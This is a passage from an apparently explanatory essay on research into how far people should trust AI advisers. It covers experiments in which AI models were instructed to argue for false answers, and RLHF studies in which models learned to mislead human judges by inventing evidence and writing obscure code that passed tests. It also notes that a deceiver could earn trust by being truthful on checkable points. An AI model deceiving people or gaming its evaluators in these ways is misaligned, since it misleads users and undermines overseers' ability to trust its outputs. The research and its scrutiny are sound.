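With feedback, the likelihood ratio nearly doubled over four conversations in both experiments. In Experiment 1, an outsider who starts at 50% would move to 59% after a conviction in the first conversation, and to 73% after a conviction in the fourth. The rates for each conversation come from at most a few dozen people, so the exact values are uncertain.

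The ratios of 1.6 and 1.7 without feedback depend on the choice of questions. In the first four conversations, people discussed questions they were very confident about, and some could tell that the adviser was wrong. They didn't use this to judge how reliable the adviser was, and in the fifth conversation its record made no significant difference to how often they followed it.

A good record is useful only if the adviser keeps behaving as it did before. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, the adviser was as likely to be wrong as right, whatever its record. It convinced people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a ratio of 0.9. Advisers that had been right four times in a row convinced people of false answers 96% of the time. A persuader who wanted to mislead someone about one important question could therefore gain that person's trust by telling the truth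 about everything the person could check.

Students in Experiment 3 also learned from an adviser's record when it gave no reasons. Half saw only a one-line hint claiming that a particular answer was correct. When these students got feedback, 25% switched to a false answer if the earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if the earlier hints had been wrong. Conversations convinced people much more often than hints did, but the record affected both. People seem to have learned how often the adviser was right, which they could do without following its arguments.

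Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, it convinced 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Good advice could raise that rate only slightly, and feedback mostly helped people by showing them when to trust the AI less. Even then, they didn't know why it had been wrong. In Experiment 1, people whose adviser had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

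### When true answers had an advantage

Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when two conditions held. The first was that the person was already confident. Confidence mainly protected people who were right. In the researchers' fitted model, an AI arguing for a falsehood convinced 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people with a wrong answer, the AI's success in arguing for the truth fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range of confidence. Being convinced by the AI therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.0 in favour of its claim being true among unsure people, and 1.3 among confident ones. Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, as 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

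The second condition was that the adviser had to argue. In the no-feedback half of Experiment 3, conversations convinced 81% of people when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints convinced 25% when they were right and 32% when they were wrong. If conversations had favoured the truth only because true answers looked more plausible, people should also have accepted true hints more often than false ones. When an adviser has to explain a false answer, a confident listener can object to the explanation.

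AI advisers gave up their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations where it was false and in only 1 of the 1,467 where it was true. More than half of them gave up when they had to defend a false answer about how fast a sourdough starter grows, probably because the arithmetic made it hard to stay consistent. When the researchers left out the conversations in which the adviser gave up, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance. All of those conversations were with GPT-4.5. GPT-5, the adviser in Experiment 4, didn't give up in any of its 702 conversations, so listeners can't count on newer models to give up when they are defending a false answer.

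Human advisers had more trouble than the AI arguing for false answers they didn't believe. When an adviser and the person they were advising had started with the same answer, and the researchers told the adviser to argue for the other one, the adviser succeeded 74% of the time if that answer was true and 26% if it was false. When advisers argued for their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. The questions both people had got right may also have been easier, which would make a false answer harder to defend.

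Human advisers also gained little from a good record. The AI won 90% of last conversations after giving four right answers and 55% after giving two right and two wrong, while human advisers won 51% and 45%. Human advisers often couldn't explain why the true answer was true, and they made a false statement in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, such as one adviser's claim that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall.

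The AI's false statements were a much better sign of a wrong answer than its failure to convince people. It made at least one false statement in 96% of the conversations where its answer was false, compared with 4.8% of those where it was true. Finding a false statement would therefore multiply the odds that the adviser's answer was wrong by 20 for the AI, but by only 2.5 for a human. Checking statements wouldn't work as well against an adviser that misled people with true statements, as GPT-4o often did when it was told to be accurate while promoting conspiracy theories. Jones and colleagues had told their advisers that they could lie, and these advisers almost never misled people without also making a false statement.

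### Training on people's approval

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to argue for a side. Developers can also make a model more convincing without meaning to, by training it on people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards came from stand-ins for human judgement, such as a model trained on people's preferences between chatbots.

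People then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. They accepted 6 to 14 points more of the answers, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The researchers also measured how often people accepted wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Highest possible likelihood ratio before | Highest possible likelihood ratio after |
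|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Questions, model trained on chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The last two columns assume that people accepted every correct answer, which makes the likelihood ratio of approval as high as possible. After training, learning that a judge had accepted an answer to a question in the first row could raise someone's confidence that it was correct from 50% to at most 60%. The question-answering model had learned to invent evidence that sounded more convincing and to keep its false arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people tried.

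Later work has cast doubt on how much of this ordinary training would produce. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages. When a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, the model can raise its reward only by sounding better.

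Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the change of model also seems to have mattered. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problems.

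Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people who judge AI answers often lack full information too. However, they don't mention the shortened passages in their paper, and they describe the training as standard. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can work out the answer than about RLHF in general.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to mislead its judge, a weaker model, even though the judge could see the whole mathematics problem.
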